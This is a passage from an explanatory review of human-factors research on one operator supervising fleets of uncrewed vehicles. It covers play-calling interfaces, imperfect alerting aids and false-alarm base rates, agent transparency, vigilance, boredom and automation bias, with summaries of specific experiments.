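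A play is the name of one of these tasks. The operator calls a play to authorise the software to use any combination of subtasks that the hierarchy allows under that name. A planning program then fills in whatever the operator did not specify, or reports why it cannot.

### One play from order to assignments

Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype for planning missions before take-off. One of the prototype's three plays is "airfield denial", an attack on an enemy airfield. With four aircraft available, the play might unfold as follows (the assignments in step 4 are invented).

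1. The operator selects "airfield denial". The shared task list specifies that this involves flying in, attacking and leaving, and that it may include suppressing air defences before or during the attack.
2. The operator clicks on a map to set four required points: the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point.
3. The operator presses "Finish Plan". The planner divides each phase into smaller tasks that the aircraft's own software can carry out, and checks the plan against limits such as fuel and deadlines.
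4. The planner assigns the aircraft. It might send one ahead to suppress the air defences and two to attack the runway, and leave the fourth at home.
5. The operator reviews the plan, then accepts or changes it.
6. During the flight, another program makes small adjustments as conditions change.

At the quickest, an operator can produce a workable plan for several aircraft with five selections. The same play also accepts more detailed orders.

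| What the operator specifies | What the planner still decides |
|---|---|
| The play and its four points | Which aircraft to use, their formation and routes, and whether to suppress air defences |
| The same, plus two named aircraft to suppress air defences first | The other aircraft, the formation and the routes |
| The same, plus a dispersed approach through chosen points | The other aircraft and the remaining details of the flight |

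Short orders are faster to give but less precise. A pilot who tells an uncrewed wingman to "reconnoiter" an area lets it take any route at any speed. Miller and colleagues expected senior commanders with many aircraft to give broad orders, and junior commanders to check even the smallest steps. Miller and colleagues also often required a human to choose the target, even where the software might have been able to.

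The prototype could not yet accept prohibitions such as "do not fly through this valley", although Miller thought adding them would be fairly easy. Using plays in flight was harder because the software has to detect, for example, that a drone is already airborne and can skip the take-off step.

### The RoboFlag experiments

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) tested a simple version of Playbook in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants commanded up to eight robots against an opponent with the same number. Depending on the interface, they could call plays, direct robots manually by setting points for them to move to, or do both.

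In the first experiment, the opponent was unpredictably offensive or defensive, and the delegation interface increased the mission success rate and shortened mission times. In the second experiment, participants performed best when they could use both plays and manual control, although they rated their workload slightly higher.

The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract a command could be and in whether a play could go to one robot or several. Flexible interfaces led to better performance than restricted ones with four robots, but not with eight.

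The benefit of being able to choose between kinds of command disappeared with eight robots. This is a concern for a method intended for large fleets, but it doesn't show that plays stop working at that size, because some of the restricted interfaces had plays too. A computer simulation of the operator's work also estimated high workload when people had to choose both the type of command and the number of robots, especially with eight robots. However, the simulation assumed that people would need to intervene manually about twice as often with eight robots as with four, which partly explains why it estimated higher workload for larger teams.

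Changing from one play to another may also take time. If it takes several seconds, as Squire and others found for task switches, an operator whose opponent keeps changing tactics would lose that time with every change of play.

### IMPACT and its twelve vehicles

The US Air Force Research Laboratory led development of IMPACT, a larger play-calling system in which one operator uses air, ground and sea vehicles to defend a simulated military base. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (2022) gives the example of watching a building from the air. The operator calls the play, software recommends a vehicle based on factors such as travel time and fuel use, and another algorithm helps plan the task.

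Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) report in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* that this approach helped operators effectively manage a dozen simulated vehicles. The experiment in *Interface Design for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicles* also gave participants twelve vehicles. Its designers had first studied how base defence experts and vehicle operators worked, which makes the tasks more realistic than a game of capture the flag.

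Participants received twelve vehicles, so that number doesn't show how many they could have handled. IMPACT also combined plays with automatic route planning, vehicle recommendations and new displays. A good result for the whole system therefore cannot show how much the plays contributed. Commanders in DARPA's 100-robot field exercise used plays with real vehicles, but the exercise was not a controlled comparison.

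Plays save operators work by hiding detail, but the display used in the IMPACT evaluations seems to have hidden too much. Operators had to open a task to find important details about what a vehicle was doing, and *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* recommends showing these details at the top level. The designers made this change but, as of 2022, had not tested the new version.

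### Supervising a planner that keeps replanning

An operator can also supervise a planner that runs throughout the mission and reassigns vehicles as new targets appear. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, reports an experiment from about 2011 in which each participant had four simulated vehicles: a rotary-wing drone, a fixed-wing drone, a boat and an armed drone. The mission was to find and track moving targets and destroy the hostile ones.

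The planner was decentralised. Each vehicle ran its own copy, and the vehicles divided the tasks among themselves by auction. Each one calculated how much a task would improve its own plan and bid that amount. The vehicles then compared bids, and the highest bidder got the task. Bidding continued until no two vehicles claimed the same task. With four vehicles and ten tasks, this took less than a second.

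The vehicles were worse at deciding where to search. The computing needed to plan a search path grows exponentially with the path's length, so each vehicle planned only four points ahead and could miss a promising area further away. The operator could add a search task there, and the vehicles would then redistribute their work. The operator also identified targets, approved weapon launches and reviewed new plans. A comparison display let the operator drag an extra task into a plan to see the effect. If the vehicles lacked the time or fuel for the task, it moved back out of the plan.

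Thirty-one people each took part in three ten-minute sessions. The software prompted them to review a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the session. The researchers analysed only the nine people who consistently reviewed plans when prompted. These nine changed about 30% of the proposed plans. For comparison, one "obedient" operator completed 27 sessions, accepting every plan and never adding a search task.

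| Result | The nine collaborators compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds; no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Targets found | At least 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% more |
| Time that targets remained tracked | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

People helped most with the search, where the planner was short-sighted. They had little room to improve tracking because the software already tracked targets 79% to 99% of the time. But finding more targets did not lead to destroying significantly more hostile ones, which the researchers call the ultimate goal.

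The comparison probably overstates what an average operator would add. The nine collaborators played more video games than average and performed better than the other 22 participants, so they may just have been better operators. The obedient operator was one person repeating a simple routine, so the comparison doesn't show how much results would vary among people who always accept the plan.

The experiment gives some evidence that intervening too rarely hurts performance. The obedient operator never corrected the search and found fewer targets. The 22 participants who ignored some or most of the prompts also did worse than the nine who responded. According to Cummings and colleagues, earlier research found that operators who refuse to work with the automation can lower the whole system's performance and increase their own workload.

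Even the nine collaborators searched less area and found fewer targets when prompted to replan every 30 seconds rather than every 120 seconds. They were busy only 44% of the time on average, so overload is an unlikely explanation. The vehicles searched only when they had no other task, and each new plan could assign them one, such as tracking. The obedient operator's vehicles also covered more area when plans changed less often. The result therefore doesn't show a limit on how often people can make good decisions. The earlier experiment with four aircraft, where participants became fixated on improving the schedule, is better evidence that people can interfere too much.

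### Mixed reality and natural language

FleetScape, a recent interface with a three-dimensional headset display, lets a pilot keep a drone on autopilot, give it a new route or fly it manually. This resembles Playbook's choice between brief and detailed orders, but it applies to individual drones instead of groups. With more than ten drones, pilots tended to stop supervising the whole fleet and react to problems as they arose.

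Xu and colleagues compared different fleet sizes but not different displays, so their experiment cannot show that the three-dimensional model is better than a flat map. The evidence that the model improves awareness comes largely from what six pilots did and said.

Operators may also be able to give orders in ordinary language, as the Pentagon's orchestrator competition requires. In GURU, the system that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft, a language model translates a person's intent into structured records with defined types and units. The model has no authority over consequential actions. A separate set of rules checks each of these actions against hard limits and can block it, and a validated algorithm makes the final decision.

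These checks can stop a dangerous order, but they may not catch a safe order that the software has misinterpreted. If an operator asks for a search "along the north bank" and the language model selects the wrong river, the flight could still satisfy every safety rule. Playbook reduces this risk by giving the operator a fixed set of tasks that are defined the same way in the planner. Ordinary language lets operators request tasks that the designers did not include, but someone then has to check the translation. The system could show its interpretation on a map before acting, but this would bring back some of the review work that the short command saved.

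Grosvenor and colleagues say their strongest measured evidence comes from fluid dynamics and space operations. They present the aircraft teams as a test of whether the same design transfers to another field. To measure a benefit for operators instead of demonstrating the software, researchers would need to ask people to command the same fleet with plays and with ordinary language, then compare speed, workload and the number of misunderstood orders.

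### Plays in situations that nobody foresaw

One objection to plays is that they help only in situations their designers foresaw. The early prototype supports this objection, since it had only three top-level plays and operators couldn't create new ones. Its planner could also check a plan only against the limits it had been given. Cummings and colleagues similarly point out that planning algorithms can consider only the variables that designers identified as critical. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, warn that people who use decision aids may stop looking for options that the aid doesn't offer.

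Plays are more adaptable than fixed scripts, however, because the operator can change their details, combine them or give individual orders instead. The second RoboFlag experiment suggests that this flexibility is valuable, since participants did best with both plays and manual control. The first experiment is weaker evidence than it might appear, because although participants didn't know whether the opponent would attack or defend, designers could prepare for both of these obvious possibilities in capture the flag. A better test would include a situation that none of the plays fit.

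Another objection is that choosing and adjusting plays takes work, but plays can save time even if they often fail, and they save more with larger fleets. Suppose that calling a play takes 15 seconds and ordering robots individually takes 10 seconds each. With eight robots, the play saves 65 seconds if it works. If it doesn't, the operator has lost 15 seconds and still has to give the individual orders. On average, the play saves time if it works more than 19% of the time (15/80). With four robots, it has to work more than 38% of the time (15/40).

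This calculation leaves out the time needed to notice that a play isn't working, and any damage done in the meantime. It also assumes the operator quickly knows which play to call. The third RoboFlag experiment suggests this becomes harder with more robots, at least when people also have to choose how detailed to make the order and which robots should receive it.

Designers could have the detailed work done before a mission and offer the operator fewer choices during it. Miller and colleagues compare this to basketball, where a team develops plays in the locker room, discusses them during a time-out and calls them by name on the court. This preparation moves much of the work to people who have more time for it, but an operator who meets a situation that no play covers still has to improvise, possibly with a fleet too large to command one vehicle at a time.

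## What happens when the automation is wrong

An operator with a large fleet cannot watch every gauge and camera, so software has to point out which vehicle is failing or which image contains a target. The software can miss a real problem or target, or it can raise a false alarm when nothing is there. Designers can trade one error for the other by changing how much evidence the software needs before it alerts. According to *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), designers have generally chosen a low threshold, which produces many more false alarms than misses.

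### Reliance and compliance

Joachim Meyer (2001) distinguished two ways of depending on an alerting aid. Reliance means not checking the underlying data while the aid is silent, and compliance means acting promptly when it alerts. Misses should reduce reliance, and false alarms should reduce compliance. For example, if an aid monitoring the engines of 20 drones has missed an overheating engine, the operator may start checking temperatures between alerts, which takes time away from other work. If the aid has often reported overheating in cool engines, the operator may finish another job before looking into a new alert.

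Wickens and colleagues tested how alarm errors affected 39 student pilots, who each flew one simulated drone while a device tracked their eyes. The pilots inspected main targets, searched for camouflaged ones and watched gauges for ten system failures, which lasted 30 seconds each. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that the researchers rated as 60% reliable. One gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures.

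| Result | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures noticed while inspecting a target | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Seconds taken to respond to them | 11.5 | 4.8 | 23.3 | 14.8 |
| Seconds before first looking at the gauges | 19 | 4.5 | 16 | 4 |
| Share of looking time spent on gauges in quiet periods | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Camouflaged targets found in quiet periods | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

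The pilots' eye movements fit Meyer's distinction. Pilots whose alarm tended to miss failures looked at the gauges more than pilots who had no alarm, but they looked promptly when it sounded. Pilots whose alarm tended to go off falsely took 16 seconds to look, and apparently spent about another seven seconds checking whether the failure was real. When they were busy, they noticed fewer than half of the failures, even though their alarm had caught nearly all of them.

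Workload made a large difference. When pilots were not inspecting a target, every group noticed every failure, and even the unreliable alarms sped up their responses. The percentages are rough because each group had only about ten pilots, and each pilot faced only a few failures in the busy periods. The groups did not differ statistically significantly in how many camouflaged targets they found.

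False alarms also seem to reduce reliance, which Meyer's distinction does not predict. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students who tracked a moving target with a joystick while monitoring a hard-to-read gauge. The gauge went out of range in 40 of the 80 trials. Two versions of an automated aid each made 32 errors, all false alarms in one version and all misses in the other.

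When the aid made only false alarms, silence always meant that the gauge was safe, so participants could have ignored the gauge until an alert. Yet even before any alert, they tracked the target much less accurately than people with a perfect aid, which suggests that they were checking the gauge anyway. They also took 1.7 seconds to respond to a genuine alert, compared with 0.4 seconds for people whose aid made only misses. Misses reduced reliance but had no detectable effect on compliance.

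Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more harm overall than misses. One possible reason is that people notice a false alarm immediately but may never learn about a miss, so false alarms do more to reduce trust in the whole system. But the error rates in this experiment were extreme. The aid that made only misses caught just eight of 40 failures, so participants could mostly ignore it. The other aid alerted in 72 of 80 trials, which would be distracting even if every alert were true.

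Other evidence suggests that false alarms are less harmful. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, studied warnings about nearby air traffic and found that misses hurt performance, while a setting with four false alarms for every miss helped. Rovira and Parasuraman (2010) tested certified air traffic controllers, who did better with an aid that made only false alarms than with no aid, and gained almost nothing from one that made only misses. The false-alarm aid was also somewhat more reliable overall (75% compared with 67%), which may explain part of its advantage. Operators may also forgive a false warning about an aircraft that really is nearby more readily than one about a healthy engine.

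In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people complied more when a larger share of alerts was true, and relied more when a larger share of silences was correct. In Schuler's own experiments, people adjusted the two behaviours independently as they received feedback after each trial. This is closer to Meyer's original idea than to the results of Dixon and colleagues. Feedback may explain part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because the 2006 participants also learned after each trial whether they had been right.

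### Where an aid becomes worse than none

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon estimated how reliable an aid has to be before people do better with it than without it. They defined reliability as the share of all cases that the aid got right, including those where it correctly stayed silent. They scored 35 comparisons from 16 studies, usually as 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if significantly worse and 0 otherwise. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%. This figure is separate from the 70% rule for utilisation, which is about how busy the operator is.

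Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They removed studies without a proper comparison, added three others and measured the size of each effect instead of whether it was significant. Their 34 comparisons from 12 studies gave

d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64,

where d is the benefit of the aid in standard deviations. The line crosses zero at 65%, close to the earlier estimate, but the confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only 24% of the variation in the results.

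The crossing point is even less certain than that interval suggests. Only two of the 12 studies found that people did worse with an aid, and both came from the same research group and used similar flight tasks. Without those two studies, the line would not reach zero within the range of the data.

Those two studies also measured tasks that pilots did alongside more important ones. In the remaining studies, most participants had a single task. In one single-task study, people searching a display with a 67% reliable aid improved by about three standard deviations. Drone pilots with several tasks did slightly, but not significantly, worse with an 80% reliable alarm than with none. The fitted line therefore mixes the effect of reliability with the effect of having other tasks.

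Wickens and Dixon found that an aid's reliability mattered more under high workload, and suggested that busy people depend on the aid to save effort for their other tasks. Wickens and Colcombe add that people may keep depending on an aid after its reliability drops below about 75%, even if they would do better by ignoring it. Someone supervising 20 vehicles nearly always has other tasks, so their aid may need to be much more reliable than 70%. Designers should treat 70% as a reason to test operators with and without the aid, on their full set of tasks, before giving it to them.

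### Why most alerts can be false

Even a highly reliable aid can produce mostly false alerts if its targets are rare. Suppose 20 drones each photograph one new patch of ground every minute, and software checks the images for missile launchers. The rates below are invented.

1. In an hour, the fleet produces 20 × 60 = 1,200 images.
2. One image in 400 contains a launcher, so there are three with launchers and 1,197 without.
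3. The software detects 95% of launchers, which gives 3 × 0.95 = 2.85 true alerts an hour on average.
4. It also flags 2% of the empty images, which gives 1,197 × 0.02 = 23.94 false alerts.
5. The share of alerts that are true is 2.85 / (2.85 + 23.94), or about 11%.

The software classifies 98% of the images correctly, but nearly nine in ten of its alerts are false. Software that never alerted would classify 99.75% of them correctly. Rein and colleagues found the same problem with a program that predicts conflicts between aircraft. Its score was well above their 65% threshold if they gave it credit for every pair of aircraft it correctly ignored, and well below if they gave it none.

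The size of the fleet does not affect the share of alerts that are true. With four drones running the same software, about 11% of alerts would still be true, but the operator would get five alerts an hour instead of 27. If each alert takes 30 seconds to check, an operator supervising 20 drones would spend 13 minutes of every hour checking alerts.

This might still be worthwhile, since the operator looks at 27 images instead of 1,200. Rein and colleagues include one laboratory detection task in which people did better with an aid than without it, even though only 40% of its alerts were true. Across all the studies, they found no reliable relationship between the share of true alerts and how much an aid helped. But an operator who has just dismissed eight false alerts may look at the ninth too late.

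Designers could raise the threshold. If the software then flagged only 0.2% of empty images but detected 70% of launchers, there would be 2.1 true alerts and 2.4 false ones an hour, so almost half the alerts would be true. But the fleet would miss about one launcher an hour, up from about one every seven hours. Whether this is better depends on what a missed launcher could do and whether another drone will pass over it later.

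A fleet can also send a second drone to check whatever the first one flagged. If the second drone had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, 85% of the alerts that passed both checks would be true, and the fleet would still find 90% of the launchers. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because a second drone with the same software and a similar view may mistake the same tarpaulin for a launcher.

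### Wrong recommendations

Some aids recommend actions, and a wrong recommendation can be harder to recognise than a false alarm. In 2003, for example, US Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft that their system had misclassified as enemy missiles.

Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman (2007) studied wrong recommendations in a simulated command task. Eighteen people had to decide quickly which enemy unit to attack and which friendly unit to use. One version of the software only organised the relevant information. Three others recommended decisions in different ways, such as ranking the options or showing only the best one. The software was right either 60% or 80% of the time.

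Correct advice made decisions faster. When the 80% reliable software was wrong, people's accuracy fell more if it recommended decisions than if it organised information. With the 60% reliable software, both kinds of support led to worse decisions when they were wrong. People probably checked recommendations less when the software was usually right, and time pressure would have made a full check difficult. This fits the concern in research on levels of automation that aids which choose an action leave people worse off when they fail.

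A wrong recommendation can do more harm than a missing one. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared the two when an aid failed for the first time after a long run of correct advice. Wrong advice reduced people's accuracy much more. When advice is missing, people at least know they have to make the decision themselves. A fleet planner should therefore be able to report that it has no good plan, instead of always offering its best guess.

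### Supervising robots through RoboLeader

In the experiments above, people worked directly with an alarm or a recommendation. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2010) developed RoboLeader, a software agent for the US Army that sits between the operator and a team of ground robots. It coordinates the robots and proposes new routes when the situation changes, so the operator can deal with one agent instead of planning for every robot.

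*RoboLeader: An Agent for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* reports that, even with the agent's help, people with eight robots found significantly fewer targets and had significantly worse situation awareness than people with four. The agent helped with routes, but people still had to search for targets themselves.

In *Effects of Unreliable Automation and Individual Differences on Supervisory Control*, Chen, Barnes and Kenny (2011) had participants manage four robots with the help of RoboLeader, an agent that was right either 60% or 90% of the time and tended towards either false alarms or misses. In some conditions, friendly soldiers cluttered the scene. The type of error affected the tasks that depended on looking around (finding targets, editing routes and keeping track of the situation), and clutter made several parts of the job harder.

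Differences between people also mattered. Participants with better spatial ability, the skill of picturing positions and movements, were better at finding targets and editing routes. Those who reported better attentional control, the ability to focus and switch attention, were better at multitasking, as were those with more video game experience. These results don't show that training or gaming would make a poor operator a good one, because frequent gamers may have had better visual skills to begin with.

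Attentional control may also help explain why experiments disagree about which error is worse. In a 2009 experiment by Jessie Chen and Peter Terrence, false alarms did more harm to people with high attentional control, and misses did more harm to people with low attentional control. People who can easily monitor the raw data need an alarm less and may be quick to ignore one that gives false alarms. Those who struggle to divide their attention may depend on the alarm and so do worse when it fails to go off.

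Armed forces could select operators for these abilities, but the best candidates may not benefit from the same software as everyone else. In another RoboLeader experiment, more automation steadily improved the performance of people with low spatial ability, but people with high spatial ability did worse with the most automated version.

### Showing the plan, its reasons and its uncertainty

An operator can reject bad advice more easily if the software shows what the advice is based on. Researchers call this transparency. The US Army researchers behind RoboLeader divide it into three levels, modelled on Endsley's levels of situation awareness. If the software recommends sending a boat to inspect a pier, the first level shows the boat and its route. The second adds the reason, such as the boat being the closest vehicle with a suitable camera. The third adds the predicted outcome and its uncertainty,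 for example that the boat should arrive in six minutes unless the current is stronger than forecast.

Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested these levels in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants commanded a group of air, ground and sea vehicles, and an agent offered a preferred plan and a backup for each mission. The preferred plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because it did not reflect outside information, such as intelligence or what the commander wanted. Every participant used all three displays, which showed the plan alone, the plan with reasons, and the plan with reasons, predictions and uncertainty.

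The researchers counted correct use, where participants accepted the preferred plan when it was right, and correct rejection, where they chose the backup when it was not. Both measures are necessary because someone who always accepted the preferred plan would be right in five missions out of eight, scoring 100% on correct use but 0% on correct rejection. Greater transparency improved performance on both measures and increased participants' trust in the agent. Neither workload nor response time rose in this experiment, although earlier research had found that transparency increased both.

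That is encouraging, because more trust alone would have been a bad sign when the agent was wrong so often. But participants compared two plans for one mission at a time, and an operator judging plans for several groups at once may not have time to read the agent's reasons. The display also suited this type of error, because people who could see what the agent had considered could notice that it had left out something they knew. It would help much less if the agent's reasons looked sensible but rested on a misidentified target.

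*Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) reports similar benefits from user tests of two military interfaces, one for a robot that accompanies infantry and one for IMPACT, the base-defence system. With transparency, performance improved and people's trust better matched how well the agent was working. Later experiments with a route-planning agent had less consistent results. In one, showing the agent's reasoning made people less likely to accept bad suggestions, but adding information they found ambiguous made them more likely to do so. In the next, people had more information about their surroundings, and showing the agent's reasoning made little difference.

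### Aids that learn from examples

In most of these experiments, researchers decided in advance how often the aid would be wrong and spread its errors through the session. Image-recognition software trained on examples tends to err in conditions its training data did not cover well, so its average reliability can be misleading. Suppose such software is right 95% of the time over familiar terrain and 45% of the time over unfamiliar terrain. If a tenth of the mission is over unfamiliar terrain, its overall reliability is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. That is well above the 70% crossing point, but the operator might still do better without the software over unfamiliar terrain.

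An operator would have little warning that the aid's reliability had changed. Schuler's participants learned how much to rely on an aid by being told after each trial whether it had been right, and those who were also given the odds in advance adjusted slightly faster. On a real mission, the operator may never find out about a missed target, and odds calculated from familiar terrain would be wrong over unfamiliar terrain. A useful display would have to warn the operator when the current images look unlike the ones the software was trained on, but it could also fail to give this warning or give it when nothing had changed.

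Many vehicles in a fleet can also make the same error at once. If all 20 drones use the same software and fly over the first snow of the year, they may all start to mistake snowdrifts for vehicles within a few minutes. The operator would face a burst of alerts that seem to confirm one another. Looking at a few of the images, or checking with a different kind of sensor such as a thermal camera, would give the operator more information than the same alert from another dozen drones.

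## Missed events, boredom and complacency

Skilled operators with working alarms still miss problems. In the experiment with four aircraft, vehicles spent far longer waiting for participants to notice a problem than waiting for them to finish dealing with another one. People can overlook a problem because too little or too much is happening, so a remedy for one cause can make the other worse.

### Losing vigilance on a long watch

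People tend to get worse at detecting rare events the longer they keep watch, which researchers call the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) contrasts two explanations. Hancock (2013) attributes the decrement to the displays in typical laboratory experiments, which bore people, take away their sense of control and may not resemble those in real jobs. Warm and colleagues attribute it to automation, which makes operators monitor rather than act, however good the display is. They found a vigilance decrement in a 2005 study of uncrewed aircraft.

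If Hancock is right, fleet designers could prevent much of the decline by giving operators more interesting displays and more control, but Warm's explanation implies that each improvement in the automation will tend to make the problem worse.

### Four hours with almost nothing to do

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) examines a four-hour mission in which the software needed the operator only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Thirty-nine people took part, but software failures left usable data from only 30. Their average age was 23, and 43% had military experience.

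Each participant supervised four simulated vehicles on the same search, track and destroy mission as in the ten-minute replanning experiment. But the vehicles moved a tenth as fast and took almost an hour to cross the map. There were only four targets, and one became detectable each hour. Participants sat in groups of three in a mock control room, with magazines, snacks, their own phones and a second screen for browsing the internet. They each received $125, and the best performer could win a $250 gift card.

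The researchers used video to classify how participants spent their time. On average, people gave the mission their full attention for 34% of the time, watched it while doing something else for 22%, and ignored it for 44%. The share of time spent distracted ranged from 7% to 79%. Phones, email, books and homework took up much more of that time than conversation, food or sleep.

Full attention declined over the four hours, but people generally reacted faster to the software's prompts, perhaps because of practice. The prompts were also chat messages and a blinking button, which are easier to notice than a problem that triggers no alert.

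The best performer spent most of the session paying full or partial attention. The second best was distracted for almost a third of the time but scored only 1% lower, by regularly switching back to the mission for long enough to help the automation. Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the time.

Everyone in the experiment had access to distractions, so it doesn't establish that a little distraction made operators less bored and improved their performance, as MIT News reported. Participants who paid full attention for longer tended to perform better, although the correlation was modest (0.37, p = 0.056). The top performers show that people can look away and still do well if they look back often enough. How often they need to look back depends on the vehicles, which moved very slowly in this experiment.

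Designers could use alerts to prompt operators to return their attention to the task. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues (2012) had each participant complete one four-hour session with alerts and one without. The alerts seemed useful for people who were distracted much of the time, but possibly unsuitable for those who could concentrate without help. Using the same alert schedule for all operators might therefore annoy the most attentive ones for little benefit.

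### When more vehicles would help

The mission in Hart's experiment required participants to be busy for only 1.9% of the time, or about four and a half minutes in four hours, but they were busy for 11.4%. They created extra searches, asked for new plans and edited targets they had already identified. Participants whom the software prompted every 30 minutes were about as busy as those prompted every ten. Hart concludes that people are uncomfortable with very low workload and make work for themselves.

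Some of this extra work was useful, as busier participants tended to find and destroy targets sooner. But each additional percentage point of busy time was associated with a drop of about 0.6 percentage points in the share of time that targets stayed tracked, apparently because participants interrupted software that tracked well on its own.

More vehicles could give a bored operator more necessary work and more frequent events to keep their attention on the mission. If the required work grew in proportion to the fleet, an operator would need about 21 of these vehicles to be busy 10% of the time. For an operator who is already busy, extra vehicles mainly lengthen the queue, and waits grow steeply as the operator nears full load.

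This argument is plausible but largely untested. Hart varied the frequency of prompts, not the number of vehicles. The Yerkes-Dodson law holds that people perform best at a moderate level of demand and worse when demand is lower or higher. Hart's results neither confirmed nor refuted this for low demand, because all three groups made themselves about equally busy.

A mission can also be dull for hours and then overwhelming for ten minutes. A fleet large enough to keep the operator interested during the quiet hours may be too large to supervise when several vehicles have trouble at once. Giving the operator other useful work that can be dropped immediately, such as reviewing earlier images, would probably relieve boredom more safely than adding vehicles.

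### Changes on a busy display

Participants in the experiment reported in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) missed changes on a map, but boredom cannot explain this because each mission lasted only five minutes and gave them four tasks. They identified targets found by a drone, helped a ground vehicle whenever it stopped, answered radio messages and watched the map, which showed the targets. Eight times in each mission, a target's icon jumped two squares, and participants were supposed to press the space bar when they noticed.

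The 16 participants noticed 35% of the jumps that happened while they were working with the drone. They noticed only 13% when the ground vehicle had stopped and its status bar was flashing. During drone work, raising the workload from 10 targets to 20 reduced the share of jumps they noticed from 42% to 28%.

Change blindness is the failure to see a change in plain view. Movement on a screen usually attracts the eye, but another flash or movement at the same moment can mask it. In Paula Durlach's 2004 experiment with a military map, people noticed 79% of changes in an icon's position, but only 37% when a window closed at the same time. This is a serious problem for fleet displays because an alert about one vehicle can hide a change in another.

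When the bar flashed in the 2009 experiment, participants also had to open the ground vehicle's camera view and decide whether it should continue or take another route. Some of the missed jumps may therefore reflect fixation, where an operator stays focused on one vehicle or problem and neglects the others. The operator keeps getting new information and a decision to make from the vehicle in trouble, and nothing prompts them to look for a quiet problem elsewhere. Parasuraman and colleagues did not measure how long people stayed with the ground vehicle, so their experiment is only indirect evidence of fixation. The participants who kept adjusting their schedules in the four-aircraft experiment are a clearer case, though they were fixated on a planning tool instead of a vehicle.

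Interruptions cause a similar problem after they end. An operator who returns to the display has to remember what they were doing and work out what has changed. If a drone turned while they were away, they see it in its new place but missed the movement that would have drawn their attention. This may partly explain why participants in the missile-control simulation were less aware of the main task after reading instant messages.

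A display could highlight whatever changed during the interruption. *Change detection support for supervisory controllers* (2018) tested this support for people supervising highly automated ship controls. The researchers concluded that it had potential value, especially for operators with low situation awareness. However, it unexpectedly raised workload when there had been no interruption, so it might be better to show the changes only when an operator returns. The study did not involve a fleet, where the list of changes could be much longer.

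### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. Automation bias means following a decision aid without properly considering other evidence. It can lead to errors of omission, such as missing a fuel leak because the software didn't report it, or errors of commission, such as sending a drone home on the software's advice although the fuel gauge reads full. In Dunlap's experiment with combat aircraft, operators made errors of commission when they attacked more non-targets after getting used to accepting the software's proposals.

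*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on complacency and automation bias and explains both mainly through attention. Complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated one for the operator's attention. An operator guiding one drone out of trouble is likely to take attention from another that has flown itself safely all morning. Every uneventful check then makes the next one seem less necessary. In automation bias, the operator attends to the recommendation but too little to the data that might contradict it.

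Wickens and colleagues treated accepting wrong advice from an aid as automation bias, and responding poorly when advice was missing as complacency. They found that wrong advice did more harm, which suggests that automation bias was more damaging than complacency, at least the first time an aid failed.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Practice did not remove complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent automation bias. These findings don't show that experts are as susceptible as novices, which would require comparing the two groups on the same task. Automation bias also affected teams, so a second person looking at the same recommendation may not catch an error.

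Some researchers think operators are often called complacent for behaving sensibly. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because even someone who checks as often as they should will miss some failures. In their view, operators are complacent only if they check less often than the best available strategy requires.

Suppose an operator has 20 drones and takes five seconds to check each one. A full round takes 100 seconds, so the operator cannot check every drone every minute. Checking each drone every five minutes would take a third of the operator's time, which may be all they can spare. If a silent fault causes a crash after one minute, this operator will catch one fault in five. An accident investigator might attribute the other four misses to complacency, even though the operator did not have time to check more often.

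This is a good reason to be careful with the word "complacency", especially in accident reports. People can still be complacent, in the sense of checking less often than they should. To identify complacency, researchers would have to calculate a reasonable checking rate from how often the system fails, how much harm a miss causes and what else the operator has to do, then compare it with how often operators actually look. Either way, the fleet gets less checking than it needs.

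### Automation that responds to the operator

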